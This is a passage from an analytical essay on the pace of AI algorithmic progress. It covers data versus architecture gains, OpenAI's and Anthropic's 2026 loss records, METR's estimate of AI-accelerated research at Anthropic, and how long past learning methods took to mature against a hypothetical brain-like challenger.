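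Only the hardware figure has an independent basis, Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rise about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 6 over seven years. Byrnes chose the other three figures to be plausible and to make up the remaining factor of 100. The check therefore shows that his account can fit the facts, but so would many other splits. He expects data to be a large part because the two models were trained on very different text. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on a carefully filtered collection of educational pages, which is well suited to a test of knowledge and reasoning.

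Gundlach did a similar calculation for an earlier replication of GPT-2 that cost $672 in 2024. Hardware about 11 times cheaper and a third as many operations bring the cost from $50,000 to roughly $1,500. That leaves a factor of 2.25 for running the chips better, close to Byrnes's 2.5. The agreement may be luck, because Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. The two calculations also use different hardware figures. Gundlach's has hardware becoming 11 times cheaper over five years, while Byrnes's has it becoming six times cheaper over seven. If 11 were right for nanochat, everything other than hardware would account for a 55-fold reduction in cost instead of a 100-fold one.

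### How much came from better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that people credit algorithms with gains that came from better data. The main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025. Its design and training set-up are almost the same as those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it does far better on the usual tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of artificial text on mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares this to a child drilled for one exam since birth, who will get a better mark than an equally bright child who grew up in a jungle.

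Millidge acknowledges that the essay contains no detailed measurements, and proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Millidge strongly expected it to be the change in data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. Loss isn't comparable across different training texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth a factor of 3.7.

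The measurements support Millidge's bet, at least for small models. The yearly gains were 1.51-fold from data and 1.24-fold from recipes, which compound over six years to about 12-fold and 3.7-fold. Multiplying those would give 44-fold, but changing both together gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Separate measurements overstate the combined gain, as they did for the parts of the transformer.

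Large models may benefit less from careful selection of training text, because they can take in nearly everything, whereas a small model has so little room for what it learns that poor text does a lot of harm. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes may have been to make large training runs possible. Many recipe changes keep a long run from failing or let it use more chips, and they would look almost worthless in a test this small. The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a 2020s collection with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the tests were in everyday English.

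Gundlach draws a different lesson from the replications of GPT-2. Matching the largest GPT-2 on one test took under 30 billion tokens of the newer text, compared with about 100 billion in the original training, but OpenAI had trained the model on the same text many times. With more text and fewer repeats, the company could have saved much of that compute without any improvement in quality. Gundlach puts the gain from quality alone at two- to fourfold, but is more willing to credit data for scores on specialised tests. Training on text that resembles a test raises a model's score on it, but doesn't necessarily make the model better at unrelated work.

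### Gains that remain unexplained

Some estimates of progress are much higher than any of these breakdowns, including Ho's tenfold a year for Epoch AI and the rates in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Ho isn't sure that better data and scale-dependent gains can fully explain such rates, partly because some of the studies that found very fast progress tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs. Training on those outputs is one of the main ways that data could produce such large savings. Ho also points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data might explain but scale-dependence can't.

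Mixture-of-experts designs could fill part of the gap. Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a third, with gains of three- to sixfold depending on what fraction of the network each token uses. These designs need more text per active parameter than ordinary ones, so comparisons that give both the same amount understate the benefit. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would close more than half of the remaining 6.5-fold gap on a logarithmic scale, and replacing it with 20 would more than close it. The estimates vary too widely to tell which is right.

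Overall, the evidence supports a slow rate of improvement in the core algorithm at small scale, somewhere between 1.2 and 1.6 a year since 2019. It is a much weaker guide to a leading company's work as a whole, because the experiments are small, mostly leave out reinforcement learning, and can't include methods or data that companies keep secret.

### What this does to a challenger's lead

If the incumbent improves 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold, a lead of any size lasts 4.2 times as long. For a challenger that doesn't learn from text, the incumbent's gains from data have to be included too. The yearly rate is then 1.57 from Patel and Han or 1.7 from Byrnes's figures, and a thousandfold lead would last 13 to 15 years, more than twice as long as at threefold a year. These rates are probably too low for today's leading companies, which also gain from reinforcement learning, but they make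 the lower end of the 3 to 10 range more believable than the upper end.

Scale-dependence also affects how much of the incumbent's measured progress would reduce a challenger's lead. Most of the 3,360-fold gain is over LSTMs, but a challenger is a different method, and its loss may fall with compute as steeply as a transformer's. If it does, training both with more compute wouldn't change the challenger's lead. The part of the measured rate that came from scaling up transformers then wouldn't shrink the lead, so using the full rate as g would be too pessimistic about the challenger.

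Even if nobody improved the transformer, a new method's lead would shrink with scale if its curve were flatter than the transformer's. Suppose the method had the LSTM's slope but was 100 times as efficient as a transformer at 10¹⁸ operations. With the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, its lead would fall to 17-fold at 10²⁰ and 2.8-fold at 10²², and would disappear at about 1.4 × 10²³. At the scale of GPT-4, the transformer would be about seven times as efficient as the new method.

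Small tests can overstate a new method's lead even when it improves with scale at the same rate as an ordinary transformer, because some improvements to transformers barely help at that size. If mixture-of-experts makes a transformer 2 times as efficient in a small test and 20 times as efficient in a full-sized run, a tenfold lead over that transformer in the small test would disappear in the full-sized run. Transformers with such improvements are hardest to beat at the largest scale, where a small group can't afford to run the comparison.

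Tests on small models can also understate a new method's advantage. In 2017, they would have understated how far the transformer would pull ahead of the LSTM. A brain-like method might also improve faster with scale than the method it challenges, but the mistake that Chinchilla corrected shows the risk of extrapolating such a trend far beyond the largest model tested.

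## Whether the pace will quicken or run out

The calculations so far assume that language models improve by the same factor every year. Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company has released the data needed to tell by how much. Faster progress would shrink a brain-like method's lead more quickly, but language models would also reach any limit on their efficiency sooner.

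### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, which have gone through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

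Most of the later improvement came in a short period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4 in almost three years, and that the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

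### From loss to efficiency

It's tempting to conclude that language models now become more efficient seven times as fast, but a fall in loss can come from better methods or from more training compute. On the simple scaling law, where loss falls as C^(−b), the old method would need (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1/b) times as much compute to reach the new loss. Dividing by the actual growth in compute leaves the part that better methods contributed:

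efficiency gain = (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1/b) ÷ growth in training compute

In one year at the new rate, the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.744. The table gives the efficiency gain for two invented values of b and two invented rates of growth in compute.

| Exponent b | Compute the old method would need | Gain if compute grew 5-fold | Gain if compute grew 15-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 times as much | 9 | 3 |
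| 0.1 | 6.7 times as much | 1.3 | 0.45 |

The same fall in loss could therefore mean that methods improved ninefold or hardly at all. The last figure would mean that methods got worse, which is unlikely, so that combination is probably wrong. A floor under the loss would change all of these numbers again. OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would love to see it with training compute there instead. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out g from the record without knowing the compute used to train each model and the slope of the company's own scaling curve.

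The slow years are also odd. At 0.022 a year, with b at 0.05, effective compute would have grown only 1.6-fold a year, although training compute alone grew fivefold a year across the industry. Either OpenAI's curve is flatter, with b nearer 0.015, or the company put little of its growing compute into pretraining.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it practically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, the company had a model nicknamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply that research to computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three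 to four months. That leaves time for a few larger runs, perhaps overlapping. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this is what happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

If gw is right, the average rate over the slow years and the fast months together is a better guide to the future than either rate alone. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years. That is 0.043 a year, twice the slow rate and a little over a quarter of the fast one.

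The next year should help to show whether the fast rate came from clearing a two-year backlog of delayed research. If it did, progress should slow once that backlog is gone, unless a second one follows. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. From 0.76, that would take five or six months at the fast rate and about three years at the slow one.

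Another possibility is that the measurement changed. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. If a model's errors on a 1,000-token file add up to 900, its loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss rises to about 0.95. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which would tend to make later models look worse. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the earlier years look too flat, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall that began two years later.

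The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the wider worry that the curve's shape is an artefact. Recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but allows that it could be. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports some evidence against the worry about code. Ivanov measured the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and corrected for their tokenizers. The losses on the three collections rose and fell together, and the choice of collection made little difference to the results. However, OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more sharply than the developers of these models did.

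The remaining explanation is that OpenAI now finds better methods faster. But OpenAI says that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. It would be strange to forecast this for next year if the avalanche had already explained the fall in 2026. In gw's account, methods also really improved, but human researchers made the improvements at an ordinary pace, and they arrived close together.

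Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly. Still, the milder change at Anthropic, which had no such pause, is weak evidence that OpenAI's pause accounts for much of the sevenfold figure but not all of it.

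### Why test scores show no matching jump

Scores on tests of ability don't suggest that OpenAI's models began to improve seven times as fast overall. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, has no break in early 2026, and neither does METR's own index. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working through a problem. A model can get better at this, and score higher, while its base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between this ability and the strength of the base model has varied among OpenAI's models, and neither index limits how much a model can write.

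So a company might gain mostly from longer reasoning in one year and mostly from better pretraining in the next, while its scores rise steadily. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR describes the note as a less reviewed kind of publication. The hypothesis fits Kaplan's report that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised ECI scores a great deal but barely changed the loss.

Ivanov's analysis of 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 lets us estimate roughly how much progress pretraining loss misses. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss ran at about 52% of the overall pace, with a confidence interval of 35% to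 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models. If it roughly does, a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls would change the overall pace by much less than sevenfold.

The indexes do show an earlier change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of ability, then checked how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, including ECI, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or kept rising. The fourth measure, in which models have no tools and five attempts to submit working code, showed no speed-up. The three that sped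 up are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether research itself has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

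The main measurement, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, shows its models' scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

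METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Readers can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

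Some critics accept the faster pace but dispute its cause. nostalgebraist looks at each company separately in a comment on METR's findings, added later to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the leading edge as a whole did not speed up twice. AI agents can't have caused OpenAI's jump, because in 2024 they weren't good enough to help much. Anthropic's jump might then have come from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

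This seems to me the best objection, since it explains two breaks with one cause and fits the two straight lines in Epoch AI's analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and no other change of pace. But Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account, and recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

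dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found a compromise. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 or 1.7 times as steep as before also matches the scores well. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. There are few points on the chart and the error bars are large, so it could also be noise.

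Tadepalli's quarrel is with the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute fixed, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If both inputs double, the rate doubles too. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50% after accounting for growth in research compute. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the compute for thousands of small experiments is separate from the compute for a final training run. But it does change the forecast, because chips for experiments cost money and are in limited supply. A speed-up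 that depends on them is harder to sustain than one that comes from AI doing more of the work.

### What a doubled pace would do to g

Doubling the pace of progress on a capability index takes more than a doubling of g. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace requires efficiency to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because efficiency gains compound, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of 16-fold (3^2.5) to 27-fold (3^3).

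The next table shows the same calculation for different speed-ups, assuming that efficiency used to improve threefold a year and that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Speed-up in capability scores | New yearly gain, g | How long a thousandfold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6.3 years |
| 1.1, METR's lowest figure | 3.9 | 5 years |
| 1.4, all developers | 8.9 | 3.2 years |
| 1.9, METR's main figure | 34 | 2 years |

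These estimates are probably too high. Scores rose partly because models write more before answering, which uses more compute per answer but doesn't make better use of training compute. Developers also target their training at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. A 34-fold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with what anyone has found by studying models' components, even allowing for secret methods. The all-developers figure gives a more believable result, close to the tenfold guess that Anson Ho made for Epoch AI in February 2026, before METR's visit.

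Keeping up a doubled pace also takes more and more effort. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In it, doubling the growth of efficiency with no extra compute takes 4 times as much research labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. The easy ideas then run out sooner, and each further improvement takes more work to find. The number of human researchers grows only as fast as it did before, so AI has to supply a growing multiple of their work to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the multiple needed now is about 10, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

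If AI's help keeps growing that fast, progress could keep accelerating, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If it levels off, progress should slow again as ideas get harder to find, even without a hard limit on efficiency. Cautious forecasts, at least, have been too low so far. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Limits on further gains

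Chip-specific engineering has a hard limit. Recent training runs use 38% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, so perfect software would make them at most 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. At a gain of 30% a year, engineers working on the same chips would reach that limit in two to four years. That would end one source of falling costs, but it wouldn't affect a challenger's lead in the number of operations needed for training.

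No comparable ceiling is known for learning algorithms or data. The argument there is about whether returns to research diminish faster than the effort grows. Forecasters often use a number called r to summarise this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Once AI does the research, better software means more research effort. Each round of improvement is then larger than the last if r is above 1, even with no new chips, but if r is below 1, each round is smaller and progress fades.

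Efficiency gains that grow with training compute complicate the estimate of r. Davidson imagines that mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. A company that adopted them in 2020 and then enlarged its training runs a thousandfold would credit research with a fourfold gain, though much of it came from the extra compute. If AI took over research while the supply of chips stayed roughly constant, the company would get only the gain available at its existing scale.

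Davidson's example shows how large this error could be. The company's yearly gain is 3.3-fold at its 2026 scale but 2.5-fold at its 2025 scale. In growth rates, the second figure is about 24% lower than the first. Correcting for this would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.91, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up, while an r of 1.5 would fall to 1.14 and stay above the threshold. Davidson made up these inputs to illustrate the method, so the 24% is not an estimate of the real error.

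Davidson thinks the real correction is small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute that grows fivefold a year grows only about 1.5-fold in three months. Each measurement therefore includes little of the gain from scaling up, and old inventions aren't counted again whenever training runs grow. The inflation is much larger in historical studies that compare today's largest models with a design from a decade ago. Davidson also guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from yearly comparisons like the one in the example. If the same 24% applied to them, tenfold would become about sixfold, and a thousandfold lead would last 3.9 years instead of 3.

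The right figure for the shrinking-lead argument depends on language-model developers' training budgets. While their training runs keep growing, they get the extra gain included in the higher figure, and a challenger that benefits less from scale loses ground by that amount. If chip supply limits that growth, the lower figure is the better guide.

METR's work at Anthropic is only weak evidence about these limits. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubled pace as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments would cap progress at several times today's pace, which the doubling doesn't test. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the coming twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the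 analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson now considers runaway progress more likely than before, but says it could still go either way.

Companies might also slow down deliberately. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov's result suggests that such a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of improvement, since scores kept rising among models with the same loss. A brain-like method that doesn't learn by predicting text would have no comparable loss, so the cap would slow only language models unless the agreement included other limits.

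### A challenger that appears in 2027

The evidence can't narrow the yearly gain over the next few years much further than between 3-fold and 30-fold, with 10-fold near the middle. The low end would be right if the fast progress of 2026 came mostly from a backlog and a late switch to reasoning models. The high end would require METR's main figure to hold and nearly all of the extra progress to come from more efficient training. A rate near 30-fold probably couldn't last long, since it would produce about a thousandfold gain in two years, as much as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projected for about a decade.

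Timing now matters more than it did when the rate of improvement seemed constant. Suppose language models improved threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and improve tenfold a year from 2026 on. Suppose also that a competing method takes four years to mature and doesn't improve in that time.

| Challenger | Lead when found | Lead four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the start of 2023 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
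| Found at the start of 2027, with the same lead over the newer language models | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Found at the start of 2027, needing as much compute as the 2023 challenger | 3.7 | 0.0004 |

The 2023 challenger would have narrowly kept its lead, maturing 3.7 times as efficient as the incumbent. A challenger found in 2027 with a thousandfold lead would have to mature in a little under two and a half years to do as well. If language models instead improved threefold a year from 2027 on, it could take the full four years and still be 12 times as efficient as the incumbent.

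Byrnes's guess belongs nearer the table's last row, because he compared brain-like AI with the language models of 2022 and assumed it would need a fixed amount of compute. Language models have already closed most of that lead for any result that GPT-4 could reach. At a tenfold rate, the rest would last about seven months. For work that language models still can't do, nobody has a figure for the starting lead, and Byrnes doesn't think they will ever do all of it.

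The faster rate would matter much less if language models were close to their limit. If they had only a hundredfold left to gain after the start of 2027, improving tenfold a year would take them to the limit in two years, and a challenger's thousandfold lead would never fall below tenfold. If they had ten-thousandfold left to gain, the same challenger would be behind from the start of 2030.

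## How long a new learning method takes to mature

A challenger's maturation time, T in the formula, is the time from a working core idea to a system that can compete. Nobody can measure T for a method that doesn't exist yet, but three earlier methods show how long maturation has taken and why.

### What has to be built

A new learning method usually starts as a short program that trains a small model slowly. Someone then has to write kernels for it, which are low-level programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. Without good kernels, a method can be slow even if it needs few operations.

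This happened with attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. The standard code wrote a large table of intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and read it back, so the chip was idle much of the time. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) divided the table into blocks small enough for the memory on the chip itself, which is about ten times as fast as main memory, and recalculated some results instead of storing them. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, their code performed 13% more operations than the standard code but moved a ninth as much data, and it finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Training the whole GPT-2 model became up to three times as fast. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the typical speed-up over standard attention code is two- to threefold.

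Researchers had already published many approximate versions of attention that needed far fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues point out that many of these ran no faster in practice and never became popular. A brain-like method could have the same problem, since needing a thousand times fewer operations helps much less if the chip spends most of its time fetching data.

Training also has to stay stable as models grow. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, but rounding errors can make a training run fail. When Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16-bit numbers in *Switch Transformers* (2021), the run diverged. Training with 32-bit numbers worked but was 17% slower. They got both speed and stability by using 32-bit numbers only in the small component that chooses an expert for each token. In 2025, eight years after the transformer was introduced, researchers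 were still studying such failures (*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*).

Before training, developers also have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how much each training step changes the parameters. The best values often depend on the size of the model, and nobody can afford to try dozens of values on a full-sized one, so developers need rules that predict good settings for a large model from tests on small ones. In 2022, five years after the transformer, Greg Yang and colleagues published a way to set up networks so that the best step size for a small model also works for a large one. The Chinchilla correction came the same year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake went unnoticed until then partly because finding it took a series of huge training runs.

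A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to write code that divides the work among thousands of chips without leaving many of them idle. The best way to divide it depends on the method. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the experts are on different chips, so each token has to travel to its expert's chip and back.

Running the finished model takes different software again. A language model keeps a record of the text so far for every user, and these records can waste a lot of memory. *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) describes PagedAttention, a technique from the vLLM software that reduces this waste. A brain-like system that kept learning during use might need quite different software, because thousands of users can share one fixed set of parameters but can't easily share a set that changes with each user.

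Developing a new learning method takes engineers who know it. Byrnes argues that the new method would save time here, because the growth of language models has already produced many experts in machine learning, parallel computing and chips. They would know the hardware well, but they would still have to learn what a healthy training run looks like for an algorithm that nobody has trained before.

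### How long three earlier methods took

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and it immediately beat existing systems at translation. OpenAI introduced its first GPT model a year later, GPT-2 in February 2019, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Developers spent most of those three years scaling up. They had to discover that predicting ordinary text teaches a model other skills, write code to split large models across chips, measure scaling laws, and pay for big enough clusters.

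A learning method with a large enough advantage can compete before its tools are finished. GPT-3 was far ahead of other language models even though OpenAI trained it without FlashAttention, a kernel that arrived two years later and can make training a smaller transformer up to three times as fast.

State-space models process text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary of it, so they need less computation on long texts than transformers, which process each token using all the earlier ones. Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published S4, an influential early version, in late 2021. It did very well on long sequences but lagged behind transformers on language. S4 updated its summary in the same way for every token, which allowed a fast mathematical shortcut but made it hard to store information selectively. In Mamba, released in December 2023, Gu and Tri Dao let the update depend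 on the token. That ruled out the shortcut, so they wrote a new kernel that sped up the computation by keeping the summary in the chip's fast memory, which Dao had also exploited in FlashAttention. Three months later, AI21 Labs released Jamba, a commercial model that combined Mamba and transformer layers.

How long the method took to mature in this case depends on which version counts as the core idea. It took almost two and a half years from S4, nearly all of it spent improving the idea itself, and three months from Mamba. A claim that a new method will mature quickly is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the time is counted from an early version like S4 or a later one like Mamba.

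Mixture-of-experts took the longest to mature. The idea dates from 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied it to large language models in January 2017. Four years later, Fedus and colleagues blamed its limited use on complexity, the overhead of moving data between chips, and unstable training. They added that software libraries and chips were still better suited to dense matrix multiplication.

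One difficulty was that tokens weren't distributed evenly among experts. The chips needed the size of each expert's workload in advance, so every expert got a fixed number of places. If too many tokens were sent to the same expert, the extra ones missed that step of processing, and if too few were, the chip wasted work on empty places. Fedus and colleagues added a penalty for uneven distribution. They also sent each token to a single expert, although earlier researchers had thought a model needed to compare at least two to learn which to choose.

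The resulting model reached a given quality up to seven times as fast as an ordinary transformer with the same computing resources. But software and data movement still slowed it. On the same hardware, the smallest ordinary transformer in the tests processed 1,600 examples a second, while a mixture-of-experts model designed to use the same number of operations per token processed at most 1,000.

Even a sevenfold gain didn't lead to quick adoption of mixture-of-experts. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, helped make the design popular, and many leading open-weight models used it over the next two years. The delay was probably due in part to memory requirements, since a computer has to hold every expert even though each token uses only one or a few. Mixture-of-experts remained competitive despite the delay because it modifies the transformer and benefits from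 most other improvements to transformers. A separate method wouldn't get those improvements automatically.

The table applies these waiting times to a thousandfold lead.

| Method | Core idea | Competitive model | Years | Lead left at g = 3 | Lead left at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space | S4, late 2021 | Jamba, March 2024 | 2.4 | 72 | 4 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2.9 | 41 | 1.3 |
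| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | Mixtral, December 2023 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

These examples are all successes, so they leave out methods that took longer or never matured. Like the methods they competed against, all three learn by backpropagation, run on GPUs and train on text that other people had already collected. If a brain-like method needed a different learning rule and simulated worlds to practise in, its developers would have more to build. But they might need much smaller training runs, which could save years.

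### A tuning curve from the NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a GPT-2-like model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, so the gains come from better methods and software. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

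Progress slowed sharply in early 2025. A later analysis by METR (2026) covers 82 records up to April 2026. It estimated the human effort behind them from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's reading of the code. Its figures imply roughly the following split.

| Period | Speed-up | Human effort | Labour cost of each 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 14-fold | 330 hours | $200 |
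| January 2025 to April 2026 | 2.3-fold | 1,320 hours | $2,500 |

That is a fall from about 50-fold to about twofold a year. If a challenger followed the same curve, its lead over an incumbent that improved threefold a year would grow at first and then shrink. But after the slowdown, the cost of each further 1% improvement stayed surprisingly steady. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

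The early gains came easily because other people had already done the research. METR used an AI model to help sort the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. Without the imports, the total speed-up would have been a little under fivefold. An unfamiliar learning method would have fewer ideas to import, although some general engineering tricks would carry over.

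According to Gundlach, who had an AI model sort the records by type, architecture changes contributed the most. They dominated the early records, while better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) and kernels became more common later. Nearly all the gain came from reducing the number of operations. Everything else, including using the chips more efficiently, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

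Systems work still matters. The speedrun's first version already used FlashAttention and other well-tuned software, so contributors inherited years of work on transformers. Parker Whitfill estimates that training a model like GPT-2 has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since 2019. If so, training had already become about 23 times as fast before the speedrun began. Gundlach estimates that the total reduction in cost is only about 75-fold, which would leave a factor of 2.4 from before the speedrun. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but a new method would start without at least some of these earlier gains.

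The whole effort took about 1,650 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person. That may be an underestimate, since one contributor reported some 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that METR couldn't assign to particular records. The total also excludes the work behind ideas imported from elsewhere. The two people interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

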